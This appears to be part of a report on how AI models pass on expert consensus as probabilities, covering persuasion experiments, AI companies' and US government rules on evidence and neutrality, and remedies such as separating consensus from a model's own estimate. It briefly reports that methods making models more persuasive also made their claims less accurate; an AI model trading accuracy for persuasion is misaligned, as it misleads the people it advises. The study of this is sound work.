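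The same numbers can be used to argue against consensus. If 1,000 people each rely on their own search, about 300 of them get any given question wrong. If they all rely on a model that repeats the experts, the average falls to 100, but now everyone gets the same one question in ten wrong, and nobody is left to notice the mistake. If the 1,000 searches were independent, a majority vote among them would almost never be wrong, so a society that pooled its disagreements well could beat its experts. Real searches overlap far too much for that, but when everyone asks the same adviser, they lose the disagreement that could help correct a mistake.

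Correct dissenting views also start out rare, and Hausfather himself notes that models by default give less weight to rare or newly emerging answers. A model that followed medical opinion on ulcers in the late 1980s would have recommended antacids despite the trials on *Helicobacter pylori*. Models can also repeat old views after experts have abandoned them, and they still sometimes recommend outdated guidelines. People then publish text based on a model's answers, and later models may learn from it, which would make the old view look more common than it is.

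The case for trusting consensus is stronger on questions where evidence has accumulated for decades and experts regularly find out when they were wrong. Vaccine safety and the causes of climate change are examples. A layperson who disagrees with specialists on these subjects is far more likely to have misread something than to have found a flaw.

The objections carry more weight when the evidence is recent or the experts seldom learn how their judgments turned out. The forecasts about the Mathematical Olympiad showed this for AI progress. It also applies to the origin of COVID-19, because nobody has been able to check how accurate specialists have been on similar cases. The objections also matter more for a researcher looking for a new treatment, who already knows the consensus and gains little from hearing it again, than for a patient who needs the best current answer to choose a treatment.

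### How far AI advice changes people's minds

The harm from an inherited probability depends on how much people act on it. Researchers have measured this for forecasts, political attitudes and conspiracy theories, but not with probabilities known to be inherited.

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave 991 people access to an AI assistant while they answered forecasting questions. One version of the assistant followed advice on how superforecasters think. The other was designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, meaning how often similar events happen. People with either version were 24 to 28% more accurate than a control group that used a weaker model. Excluding one unusual question raised the gain to 41% for the superforecasting assistant and 29% for the overconfident one. That even the overconfident assistant helped suggests that people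 weren't simply adopting its numbers, and may have benefited from the information it gave or from having to think the question through. The study didn't find consistent evidence that the assistants made people's forecasts more alike, as critics of consensus would expect them to.

Conversations with AI can move political attitudes by a few points to well over ten. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 models. A model set up to be as persuasive as possible moved attitudes by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. One month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42% of the initial effect remained, so a shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less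 accurate.

Changes in factual belief can last longer. In an earlier experiment, *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people talk to GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average and hadn't recovered two months later. In a 2025 follow-up, *Just the Facts*, they traced the effect mainly to the facts and counterevidence the model supplied.

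In the political and conspiracy experiments, the models tried to persuade people over a whole conversation. A user who asks for a probability and gets a one-line answer may be swayed much less. The experiments also didn't test double counting, because none of them first told people what experts thought and then had a model repeat it.

People may not double count in the way described above. Studies of human advice have often found that people move only 20 to 40% of the way towards an adviser's number. A user who starts at 50% and moves 30% of the way towards the experts' 80% reaches 59%. If a model then repeats the experts' figure and the user moves 30% of the remaining distance, they reach about 65%. Double counting partly corrects this user's initial underreaction. It becomes harmful when people already accept the experts' figure and treat the model's agreement as a reason to go beyond it.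 An experiment could test for double counting by giving one group only the experts' view, a second group that view plus a model's unexplained answer, and a third group the same information as the second plus a note that the model's answer comes from the experts' survey. If people double count, the second group should end up further from 50% than the third.

Some people reject the advice altogether. In the Astral Codex Ten essay, the writer asked the same two systems how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, verified by monitoring data centers. His own movement is working towards such a treaty. The systems gave it 1% and 2.2%, but he remained hopeful because their track record covered elections and wars, not long-term or very unusual events. That is a sensible reason to discount a forecast, although he admits it looks bad to use it the first time a forecast challenges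 his worldview. Spiro detected no influence of models on the Metaculus crowd's forecasts as a whole, though he could easily have missed a small one.

### Published rules on evidence and consensus

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave, says Claude should calibrate its uncertainty to evidence and sound reasoning, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It also says Claude should disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and shouldn't give vague answers to avoid controversy.

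Anthropic is asking for what this report calls evidence tracking, though this doesn't rule out deference. When judging the origin of COVID-19, Claude could give a lot of weight to the specialists' survey and very little to the CIA's low-confidence statement. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to change its probability just because an official body has made a statement.

Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society more than one person could, and Anthropic wants to avoid "a homogenization of views". Under the constitution, Claude should therefore also be wary of promoting its opinions and help people reason for themselves. It can do both if it explains where its estimate comes from. A number alone influences users without helping them judge the evidence.

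Anthropic acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude's behavior may not always match the constitution. An instruction to follow the evidence can't by itself remove an opinion that a model absorbed in pretraining, particularly if nothing in the model marks it as an opinion. The constitution also applies only to Anthropic's general-access models, and some specialized models don't fully fit it.

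OpenAI sets out its rules in its Model Spec, which it last updated on 29 October 2026. The document now rests on five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another value, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

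A model could meet this standard of honesty by attributing a figure to the specialists who gave it, or by giving its own estimate and saying how uncertain it is. An unattributed figure from a survey of virologists fits less well, since the model would be presenting their opinion as its own knowledge of the virus. OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, covered this under the heading "Seek the truth together" and told models not to steer users with an agenda. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in philosophy to the old one. Conflicts between evidence and consensus are nearly always hard cases, and he complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

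An executive order of July 2025 set two principles for the models the US government buys, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned these into instructions for federal agencies. The truth-seeking principle requires models to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

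This wording doesn't mention expert or official consensus, and it doesn't define "reliable information". An agency could count only the underlying studies as reliable, or it could also count its own published position. A model that contradicts the agency could pass under the first reading and fail under the second. The rule also requires models to acknowledge uncertainty, but not to get the amount right. On COVID-19, a model that answered 50% and one that answered 90% could both comply if they mentioned the gaps in the evidence.

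Agencies have some power to enforce the rule. Their contracts should let them terminate for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. They had to update their purchasing procedures by 11 March 2026 and must give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. The memorandum doesn't govern the public's use of AI, and following it is encouraged but not required for national security systems. It expires in December 2027 unless the Office renews it.

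Agencies must ask every vendor for basic documents, such as a summary of how the model was trained and tested. They may also ask for features that make the model cite its sources or show where an answer came from, and for its instructions for responding when reliable information conflicts. These optional items would help a user spot an opinion the model has repeated from its training text.

Other parts of the government are applying the principles. The Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance in May that describes them as rules agencies must enforce when they buy language models. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, drafted standard contract language. In August, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to several parts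 of the draft, including its section on unbiased AI. On 1 October, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the agency had issued the language ahead of formal rulemaking. The language included some changes that industry groups had asked for and was due to take effect on 19 October, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

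### What would help

A model could report the consensus and its own estimate separately, for example by saying that specialists gave a natural origin of COVID-19 77% on average in early 2024 and that its own estimate is 70%. A user who already knew about the survey could then ignore the first figure. But the second figure may just be the first with a small adjustment. A researcher can check by changing the survey result in the prompt from 77% to 60% and asking again. If the model's "own" estimate drops to 55%, it depends on the survey figure. Users can partly guard against this by asking for the model's estimate in a new session before mentioning what experts think.

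No published experiment appears to have tested whether this format helps users, but a similar change to how models express confidence has helped. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people overestimated models' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations, and that longer explanations raised people's confidence without improving the answers. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the models' internal confidence, people became better at judging which answers to trust. However, the rewording conveyed only the models' confidence, which can be high even for an inherited opinion.

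If the model had given the date of its information, readers would have seen that the price for Newsom was old. But the dates a model gives for its knowledge are unreliable, as the tests on cutoffs and old guidelines showed. The date of a document the model has just retrieved is more reliable than a date it recalls, though the document may report an older opinion. For example, a news story from December 2026 may quote the survey of February 2024.

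When an AI names the evidence that decided its answer, the user can count studies instead of opinions. FutureSearch's answer about colds cited 212 sources, which is too many to check, but it also gave four main reasons. Three concerned the biology of cold viruses, the project's timetable and people's willingness to use the products. The fourth was that the US doesn't track colds well enough to show that they had halved. That is a good reason to expect the question never to resolve as "yes", but it doesn't affect whether people will catch fewer colds. Someone thinking of donating to the project could set that reason aside and arrive at a somewhat higher probability than FutureSearch's 7%, which they couldn't have done if the answer had given only the number.

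Researchers have tested parts of this remedy. GPT-5.5 stopped counting one drug trial twice when instructed to group papers by trial, and Costello and colleagues' results suggest that people respond to specific facts. A model may still list evidence that had little effect on its probability estimate. The user can check this by asking in a new session what the probability would be if the most important study had never appeared. If the estimate hardly changes, that suggests the study wasn't decisive.

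Asking a question in several ways, including whether the claim is false, guards against the effects of phrasing. Hausfather notes that asking for competing explanations, or for evidence against a hypothesis, also tends to change the answer. This can bring up dissent that the model would otherwise leave out. But a user who gets 80% from ten wordings has learned only that the model's answer is stable. The ten answers still amount to one opinion, which may just repeat that of the experts.

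Showing users a live market price has the most evidence behind it. In the Bridgewater experiment, combining the price with a model's forecast gave better results than using either alone. The model should make its forecast without seeing the price, and the user should then see both numbers side by side. Models that see a price tend to stay close to it, so a user who compares such a model's answer with the price is again counting one opinion twice.

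The Astral Codex Ten essay gives a further reason to consult market prices even if AI forecasters become more accurate than human traders. Different companies' models may disagree because of bias in their training text or bias imposed by a government, and users need a common standard for choosing between them. In a market, a biased model loses money to a better one. This corrects the bias only if the models trading there don't all share it, and if the question resolves.

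Many questions people ask chatbots have no prediction market. A market on the origin of COVID-19, for example, would need an agreed way to settle bets. For such questions, a dated survey of a named group of experts is the closest substitute for a market price. The model should show the survey result as it would show a price, next to an estimate made without it.
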